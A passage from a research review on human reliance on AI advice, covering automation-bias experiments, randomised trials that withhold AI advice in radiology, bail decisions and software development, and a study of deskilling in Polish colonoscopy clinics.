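In another of the experiments, 99 people recruited online worked without the AI and then with it. They misclassified 7% of the critical samples when working alone and 37% when shown the AI's wrong labels, even though they had just shown that they could do the task. Most of them probably knew that the AI was unreliable, since about 81% of all participants in that experiment reported noticing its mistakes. People who know that a system makes mistakes evidently don't always check for them.

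Researchers have found similar losses with medical tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested about 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses in a larger experiment, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, compares people's performance with and without the AI on cases where the AI does well, moderately or badly.

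Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated, from 1 to 10, how concerned they were about the patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes. The researchers report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that, compared with working unaided, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the predictions made little difference.

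The percentages refer to how well people separated emergencies from other patients, so a decline can exceed 100%. Suppose that nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average. A 100% decline would mean that they rated both the same, and a 120% decline that they rated the other patients 0.6 points higher. The most misleading predictions therefore eliminated the difference in participants' ratings or even reversed it.

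These figures come from the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the tool would help or hurt over a typical week. A tool that badly misleads nurses about one patient in a thousand may still do more good than harm. But the comparison with unaided judgement shows the harm clearly. The comparison also complicates the previous section's assumption that an AI's natural errors tend to fall on cases people find hard. Here the algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, so its wrong advice could turn more correct judgements into mistakes.

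Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell when the predictions were wrong. The AI Frontiers article goes further and argues that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. This experiment included a dozen licensed nurses, so it can't have tested that claim very well. In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists did resist wrong suggestions better than the beginners.

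### Judging a case before seeing the advice

Wrong advice might do less harm if people make their own judgement before seeing it. Matute's group tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 150 people in Spain to read witness testimonies about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Each case had seven testimonies that all pointed towards the same verdict, though two did so less clearly. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

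One group saw the AI's assessment, chose whether to confirm or change it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their judgement before seeing the assessment. In the case with wrong advice, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. Those who judged first had no advice yet, so their score measures unaided accuracy, and the wrong advice caused the 29-point drop.

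However, judging first did not protect people for long. Once they saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. The veterinary radiologists in the previous section, by contrast, rarely revised a diagnosis they had already recorded. They may have been surer of their first answers than volunteers judging a crime, so the effect of asking for an answer first may depend on who the participants are.

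A second experiment, with 260 Spanish-speaking participants, used nine cases with testimonies that made the right verdict more obvious. The AI was wrong in three of the cases, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the testimonies pointed to innocence, those who had already seen the AI's wrong assessment gave an average rating of 28.2, against 18.1 for those who had not. When the testimonies pointed to guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. Wrong advice moved people's ratings about ten points towards the AI's assessment, while right advice made no measurable difference, perhaps because the cases were clear enough without it.

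The first experiment also shows how much a hit rate depends on what counts as a hit. When the 150 participants had to confirm or change the wrong assessment, only 25 confirmed it. Another 58 gave the right answer, and the remaining 67 changed it to "medium". The hit rate is 83% if every rejection of the wrong advice counts as a hit, but 39% if the participant must also reach the right answer. The 83% matters more in an office where any disagreement triggers a second review, but only the 39% matters if the operator's decision is final.

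Agudo and colleagues contrast this low acceptance with practice in Catalan prisons, where officials disagree with a risk assessment system called RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because the officials' figure also covers cases where the system is right. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay participants by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. But disagreeing was also easier in the experiment, where it took volunteers two clicks, than in the prisons, where a second person must validate any change an official makes to RisCanvi's estimate.

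### Errors that take effort or knowledge to catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra work. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and decided whether the AI had picked the right number for a given year and category of emissions. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to type in the correct one.

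People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect. They accepted more of the AI's errors, as the researchers expected, but also rejected fewer of its correct figures. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it.

The researchers wrote the wrong figures by hand but modelled them on mistakes language models had made with similar tables. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as a garbled digit, and about 77% of those in which a number came from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for reporting emissions, they corrected only 31%.

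The 31% may have little to do with deference to the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't tell how many people would have got these tables right alone. One table, from a BlackBerry report, suggests that lack of knowledge was a large part of the problem. The AI's figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two different ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure, and most would have accepted it if they had simply been deferring to the AI.

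The experiment was also a modest test of whether people do better when more is at stake. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by being among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. This is evidence against simple laziness, since people who were holding back might have tried harder for the money. But the stakes were far lower than when a patient's life or a professional's licence is at risk, and participants might have thought they had little chance of winning.

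Attitudes towards AI and automation mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about these a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more of the AI's errors, even after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A hit rate therefore depends partly on who takes the test. If a company tries a trap trial on volunteers who are keen on its new AI system, they may catch fewer mistakes than the rest of its staff would.

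### When there is no AI

Beck's participants, like the radiologists and Matute's volunteers, were responding to an AI that did not exist. Using a fake AI makes an experiment easier to control, because the researcher decides which mistakes appear and when. It also means lying to participants, and researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. Collins (2025) observes in *The AI that wasn't* that experimental economists have a strong norm against deceiving participants and that some of their journals reject papers for it. Psychologists and researchers who study how people use computers have no such norm.

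The economists' objection is partly practical. People who suspect a trick behave differently, and those who learn that one experiment deceived them may be more suspicious in the next. This is a serious worry for experiments that recruit online. The median participant in Beck and colleagues' study had already completed 523 tasks on the same recruitment site. Someone that experienced may guess that an "AI" with a convenient pattern of mistakes is part of the test and start to look for the mistakes, which would make the hit rate too high.

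Some researchers also lie to participants about the AI's accuracy. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, the anchoring study from the previous section, the researchers said that the model was 85% accurate, when it was right on 66.5% of the test set. They also chose 15 practice cases on which it really was about 85% accurate. Participants could hardly have discovered the truth from so few examples, since a model that is right 71% of the time gets about 11 out of 15, and one that is right 85% of the time gets about 13. The researchers argued that this was realistic because a system can perform worse in use than it did in development. But if people follow an AI too much after being misinformed about its accuracy, the experimenter is partly responsible, and their behaviour is less worrying than it would be if they had known the true figure.

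Whether participants believe the advice comes from an AI may matter less than it seems. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If physicians follow bad advice whoever gives it, doubts about the source should not change the result much. The experiment does not address the effect of suspecting that the advice is deliberately wrong.

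Researchers can avoid some of the deception by using real AI output. Language models have made this easier because researchers no longer need to build a model for each task. The physicians in Pakistan saw recommendations from a real model, though the researchers had altered some of them. If the planted error is a mistake the AI made earlier, researchers can tell participants truthfully where the advice came from and need only withhold that they chose it for the error.

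### The first error after a long run

People using automation often handle its first error worse than later ones, particularly when the system has worked well for a long time. Researchers call this the *first-failure effect*. It happens because checking seems less necessary the longer the system runs without trouble, and seems necessary again once the operator notices a failure. Beck and colleagues cite experiments on both parts of this process. In one, people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In another, people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still performed better than they did.

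*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which researchers at the carmaker Volvo staged a self-driving system's first failure. The researchers explained the system's limits to drivers and told them they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour of reliable automated driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle but had not understood that they needed to act.

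The researchers could not have learned the same thing from a second obstacle ten minutes later, because by then every driver would have known that the car might not stop. Any tester who plants several errors has this problem. Suppose 30% of a hospital's radiologists catch the first wrong mark a tester plants, and the surprise makes them careful enough to catch 80% of the next nine. The overall hit rate is (30 + 9 × 80)/10, or 75%. But when the AI makes a real mistake after months of good advice, the radiologists will be about as unsuspecting as they were before the first planted error, and only 30% will catch it. Planting ten more errors would raise the overall hit rate to 77.5%, even further from 30%.

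The first trap changes behaviour only if the operator notices it or somebody tells her about it afterwards. Otherwise, she has no reason to become more careful and may trust the AI more. This could explain why Vicente and Matute found the opposite pattern. In one of their online experiments, participants made more mistakes on the last five wrong labels than on the first five. Nobody told them when they had followed a wrong label, and 42% of those who worked with the AI did not report noticing any errors in its advice. Vicente and Matute suggest the participants may have grown tired or more trusting.

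Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and found that this had no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. But three correct figures is a short run, and the participants got no feedback. Four of the next seven figures were wrong, so anyone who had come to trust the AI would soon have encountered errors.

The mammography study has a longer run of good advice, ten cases, but its results average the first wrong suggestion with the eleven later ones. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment avoids this problem because its only wrong assessment always came last, but just two correct ones preceded it. None of these experiments matches the experience of someone who has used a good system every day for a year. The test-track experiment comes closer, but its period of good performance lasted only half an hour.

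Each operator experiences a first failure only once, so measuring the first-failure effect precisely takes many operators, and showing each one more traps doesn't help. Even with 76 drivers, the observed crash rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 39%.

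## Experiments that withhold the AI at random

A tester can withhold advice without planting mistakes or lying to anyone. The operator can see that the advice is missing, so the test doesn't depend on surprise, and the same person can work with and without the AI many times. Researchers have withheld AI at random from doctors reading old scans, judges setting bail and programmers working on their own software.

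### Reading scans with and without AI

In a *reader study*, clinicians interpret past cases and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis. Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so comparing a group that uses AI with a group that works alone requires many of them. In a *crossover* study, each clinician works both with and without AI, and researchers compare her two sets of results.

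*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospitals and estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions. For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an AI model called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and did not have access to the clinical histories.

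Crossover studies have to account for people getting faster, and perhaps better, with practice. Some of the radiologists, at a hospital group in Vietnam, read 60 patients in each of four sessions. By the fourth session, they spent about 80 seconds less on each patient than in the first. If they had all worked without AI first, the AI would have seemed to save them that time. The researchers avoided this by randomising the order. They found no evidence that order affected accuracy.

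Memory is harder to deal with, because a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer for a scan may remember it when she reads the scan alone. The radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients in every session, each time in a different one of the four ways. The researchers left at least two weeks between sessions as a *washout*, a gap that gives people time to forget. If the radiologists had remembered the AI's predictions, their later readings would have stayed closer to the AI on patients whose predictions they had seen before, but the researchers found no such effect. This also suggests that the radiologists weren't repeating their earlier answers, since any answer given with the AI's help would have carried its influence into the next session.

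A two-week gap can make a radiologist forget particular scans, but it does not undo habits formed over months of using an AI.

The other radiologists followed one of two simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Radiologists | Readings each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient once, with the four ways of working in random order | 159 | 60 | Nobody reads the same patient with and without AI |
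| Each patient four times, at least two weeks apart | 33 | 240 | The radiologists may remember earlier readings |
| Each patient first without AI, then with it | 35 | 100 | A second look at the X-ray may help even without AI |

The AI's effect on accuracy did not differ measurably between these arrangements, so their weaknesses probably mattered little here. Having each radiologist work in several ways also made the results more precise. When Agarwal and colleagues analyzed only the readings from each radiologist's first way of working, as in an ordinary comparison between groups, the standard error of the AI's effect was more than four times as large, partly because this left only about an eighth as many readings.

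### More reliance, but no more accuracy

The radiologists did rely on the AI's predictions. When they had only the X-ray, the probabilities they gave differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced this gap by four points.

But the participants did not become more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues compared each probability with a diagnosis from five experienced chest radiologists, counting a condition as present if the experts' average probability was above 50%. With the X-ray alone, participants' probabilities were an average of 22.6 percentage points away from this diagnosis. The AI's prediction increased the distance by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to +1.1. The clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points.

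This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Harm in some cases cancelled out the benefit in others. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer, but it harmed those who were confident that the patient did not have the condition, who were right more often than not.

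Someone who perfectly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement would never do worse on average for having more information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and that they treated it as independent evidence when it was partly based on what they had already seen. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives a raised probability because of the same shadow. If she takes the AI's prediction as a second reason to suspect pneumonia, she has counted the shadow twice.

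Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would leave most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. A hospital that withheld advice at random could similarly find out which scans its radiologists read better without the advice. But the best policy depends on how radiologists currently use the AI. The researchers also find that if radiologists learned to combine the AI's advice with their own judgment correctly, radiologists with AI should handle many more of the cases.

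These conclusions depend on the experts' diagnosis, which is also an opinion. When the researchers instead used as their standard the average opinion of other participants who had the clinical history but no AI, the AI outperformed only 43% of the radiologists. Across several such standards, the AI's average effect ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point deterioration. The finding that the AI gave no large average benefit is therefore better supported than the finding that it outperformed most radiologists.

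Participants in reader studies may also take less care because no patient is waiting, as discussed in the previous section. Agarwal and colleagues could test this because the hospital's radiologists had already read the same X-rays as part of the patients' care. The participants disagreed with the experts about as often as these radiologists had, in roughly 19% of diagnoses. A chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. So the participants were probably trying about as hard as usual, though they might still treat an AI's advice differently when a patient's health depends on it.

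### A risk score for half the defendants

Researchers can also withhold advice in real work, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did in the bail experiment from Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to require cash bail or accept a *signature bond*, which lets the person go without depositing any money. "Release" here means a signature bond, although some people given cash bail pay it and go free too.

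An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses the defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half. Because the judge still made every decision, the experiment could run in a court that would not let an algorithm set bail.

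The published results cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial, so they are interim. The counts in this table come from Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge released, algorithm recommended cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
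| Judge required cash bail, algorithm recommended release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail in total | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.7 to 9.5). Judges required cash bail about as often in both groups, so the score affected who had to pay bail much more than how many people did.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

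To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers needed to know how many decisions were mistakes. They counted release on a signature bond as a mistake if the person went on to commit a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed one on a signature bond. The court can observe only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

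Radiology has a version of this problem, since doctors are more likely to order follow-up tests when a radiologist reports something suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by asking experts to diagnose every patient. The same approach would not work in court studies, because experts could not tell from a court file who would have committed a crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the trial can still measure the difference in mistakes between the two groups. The invented example below has 1,000 people in each group.

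| | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a new crime | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Released, committed no new crime | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Cash bail, outcome after release unknown | 250 | 240 | −10 |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Ten fewer people committed a crime after release when the judge saw the score, so judges made ten fewer mistakes of this kind.
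2. Chance decided who was in each group, so both should contain the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. Call this unknown number *q*.
3. Judges released 600 of these people when the score was hidden. The other *q* − 600 received cash bail unnecessarily.
4. They released 620 when they saw the score, so *q* − 620 received it unnecessarily.
5. Subtracting one from the other removes *q*. Judges who saw the score made 20 fewer unnecessary demands for bail, and 30 fewer mistakes in total.

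The total number of mistakes in either group remains unknown. If *q* is 700, judges without the score made 150 + 100 = 250 mistakes and judges with it made 140 + 80 = 220. If *q* is 800, the totals are 350 and 320. *q* could be as low as 620, since at least that many people committed no crime after release, or as high as 850, since 150 people did commit one. The error rate is between 17% and 40% without the score and between 14% and 37% with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, but for any given *q* the error rate is three percentage points lower with the score.

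A court may think that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If it considers unnecessary bail half as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime, the improvement is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 instead of 30. The general formula for the change in weighted mistakes is

change = (C₁ − C₀) − *w*(N₁ − N₀)

where C is the share of all cases in which the judge released someone who committed a crime, N is the share in which the judge released someone who did not, and *w* is the weight on unnecessary bail. The subscript is 1 when the judge saw the score and 0 when the score was hidden.

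### The assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation is valid only if the score affects a defendant's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if a judge told a defendant that the algorithm had rated him as dangerous, and hearing this changed what he did after release.

The comparison also requires that showing or hiding the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, and an earlier analysis of the trial found evidence consistent with it. But a judge who sees the score in half of her cases might learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the other half. Her decisions with and without the score would then be more alike, and the 5.6 points would understate the score's influence. This kind of carryover could affect any experiment in which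 the same person works with and without advice.

The definition of a mistake is also debatable. It treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released without it, even if the person would commit the same crime after paying bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition might compare what a person would do after each decision, but this comparison would require stronger assumptions.

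### More agreement, but no fewer mistakes

When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to new crimes, they found no change in total mistakes, or in either kind of mistake, that was significant at the 5% level. The score moved judges towards the algorithm without measurably improving their decisions, as the AI had with the radiologists. The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise, but these are interim results, and a small benefit or harm is still possible.

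The researchers also estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, although it never decided a case. When the score was hidden, the judge released 195 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the court could observe whether they committed a new crime. The judge required cash bail from 89 people whom the algorithm would have released, and what they would have done if released is unknown. The most favourable assumption for the algorithm is that none of the 89 would have committed a crime. Even then, the algorithm would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 committed no crime. That seems likely, since only about 25% of the people in the study committed a new crime.

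The 89 unknown outcomes prevent an exact comparison, because each could be a mistake by the judge that the algorithm would have avoided, or a correct decision that the algorithm would have got wrong. If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally, the possible values for the difference in error rates span about 19 percentage points (2 × 9.4). Data from the other group narrow this range, because judges who saw the score released more of the people the algorithm would have released, which revealed more outcomes.

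Even with these wide bounds, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than judges did. They could not tell whether the algorithm or the judges would have released more people who went on to commit crimes. The judge working alone was clearly better if unnecessary bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. For lower weights the result was unclear, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

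The same method works for a system that was never part of the trial. The researchers gave the algorithm's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model now well behind the best systems, and Llama 3's recommendations were also too harsh.

Finally, they looked for cases in which judges should see the score. The best simple rule showed it only for people who had high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as a warning about violence. This rule would have reduced mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score, so choosing when to show it would have gained very little in this court.

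### When people refuse to work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two experiments in which programmers, unlike the radiologists and judges, chose which tasks to include. Letting them choose became a serious problem as they grew more attached to AI.

In the first experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed the tasks they planned to do on open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favourable by about 40 percentage points. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement still matters for anyone who relies on surveys.

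METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed or disallowed at random. METR (2026) reports these changes in completion time when AI was allowed:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
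| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second experiment suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), METR called the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

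In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Some developers also did not finish all the tasks on which METR disallowed AI, and one finished none of them.

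A developer who holds back tasks biases the results differently from one who abandons them. Suppose half of a developer's tasks suit AI and take ten hours without it but two with it. The other half take four hours either way. The table shows what an experiment would find if she held back or abandoned some of the tasks that suit AI.

| What the developer does | Average without AI | Average with AI | Time saved |
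|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes everything | 7 hours | 3 hours | 57% |
| Never submits half of the tasks that suit AI | 6 hours | 3.3 hours | 44% |
| Submits everything, but abandons half of the tasks that suit AI when she can't use it | 6 hours | 3 hours | 50% |

If she holds tasks back, 44% is still correct for the tasks she submitted, because METR assigned those at random, but it is too low for her work as a whole. If she abandons tasks, the comparison is biased even for the tasks in the experiment, because the set without AI has lost some of its longest ones. METR could reduce the bias from abandoned tasks by recording how long people worked before giving up, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can recover the tasks people held back.

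METR's measurements had other problems. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced different work when they could use AI, for example in code quality or the amount of testing and documentation, so the times were not always comparable.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speed-up, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is reasonable, but part of the argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since developers were badly wrong about AI's effect on their own work. Their reluctance to work without AI shows that they expect to do worse without it or dislike working without it, but not how much worse they would do.

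Employers could have the same trouble when they withhold AI at random. A radiologist who knows that the software will hide its advice on some scans can leave those scans for a colleague. To prevent this, the hospital could assign each scan to a specific radiologist before deciding whether to show the advice, and count every assigned scan in the results.

### What METR has tried since

METR proposed several new designs in February 2026. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that fewer developers would refuse to join. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect. It could also give everyone the same task instead of letting them choose.

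The other proposals are for METR to study records of how developers use AI, send out questionnaires or test AI agents working alone. These methods do not withhold AI and are easier to carry out, but they cannot directly show what a developer would have done without it.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller effect on the value of their work, with median answers of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first experiment had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual.

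METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. To study people who would normally refuse to take part, it suggests asking how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. Paying people what they asked for could bring in some of the most enthusiastic users, whom ordinary experiments miss, but it would be expensive.

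Even a trial with no refusals would have to account for AI changing which tasks people choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for each piece of code but does not help with documents, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old set of tasks would have taken eight hours without AI and takes six with it, so AI makes her 33% more productive. Her new set takes eight hours but would have taken twelve without AI, so by that measure the gain is 50%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of her work is between the two.

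People do some tasks only because AI makes them quick, so a trial that withholds AI from the tasks they do today can greatly exaggerate how much value they would lose without it. For example, a researcher might ask an AI to build an elaborate interactive chart that would have taken her a week. Withholding the AI would make the chart take a week again, but without AI she would never have made it.

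METR's most prominent recent study of AI's effect on productivity, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), did not rely on withholding AI. It examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR used internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with the full evidence, they would have to infer what the same staff would have achieved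 without AI, because nobody observed it.

On November 30, METR published a small trial of the fixed-task design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone had the same task and could use AI, nobody could hold back a task and people had less reason to refuse to take part. However, the experiment compares one AI with another, so it can't show how well the participants would have done without AI.

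## Performance after the AI has been taken away

Switching AI on and off shows what it adds to a piece of work, but not whether months of using it have changed the person. Suppose the radiologist's hospital loses its AI for a day, a year after installing it, and she reads 70% of her scans correctly when her managers expected 80%. There are three quite different explanations:

- *Lost skill*: she used to read 80% correctly, and got worse because the AI was doing part of the job for her.
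- *Skill never acquired*: she trained with the AI and never learned to read 80% correctly without it.
- *Disturbance*: she reads as well as ever, but the missing marks throw her off for a few hours.

People often call any drop in performance after the AI is removed "deskilling", but *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the loss of a skill someone once had. The difference matters to a hospital because a doctor who does worse without AI might need regular practice, proper training or just a few warm-up cases, depending on the cause.

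The 70% alone cannot tell the hospital which explanation is right, but other measurements can. The figures here are invented.

| Explanation | Before using AI | First day without it | Two weeks later, still without it | Similar colleagues who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 80% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Skill never acquired | 60% | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Disturbance | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

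When a worker does poorly without AI, an earlier unaided score shows whether she ever had the skill. The scores of colleagues who don't use AI show what she would probably have reached by now without it. This comparison matters most for a trainee, whose score may be rising even though she is learning too slowly. Testing her again later shows whether her score recovers. Practice also rebuilds lost skills, so the speed of recovery matters. Recovery within hours suggests that losing the AI disrupted her work, while recovery over months suggests that she had to relearn the skill. No study of professionals at work has yet made all of these measurements.

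### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. Clinics judge their doctors by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compared roughly the three months before with the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

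| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already acquired the skill. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided performance and found only this study.

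The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, and after the AI was introduced, their equipment switched it on or off automatically according to the date. But the trial randomised only whether the AI was on during the later period, not which patients came before or after the introduction or which doctors got to use AI. The 6.0-point difference therefore comes from comparing two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed to it.

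The comparison between days with AI (25.3%) and days without it (22.4%) does use the trial's assignment, though Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear whether all of the later patients were randomly assigned. This comparison is in effect a large set of withholding trials. It suggests that the AI added 2.9 points, with an interval of roughly −1.6 to +7.4, but it can't show how using the AI had affected the doctors.

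If using the AI did make the doctors worse, the withholding trials would also lead the clinics to overestimate its value. The system would appear to raise their detection rate by 2.9 points, even though their rate with it was 3.1 points lower than before they bought it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated AI's benefit in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients.

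### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer.

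Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were still 31% lower after AI was introduced than before. But more than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for their colonoscopy, so the researchers could not fully adjust for that.

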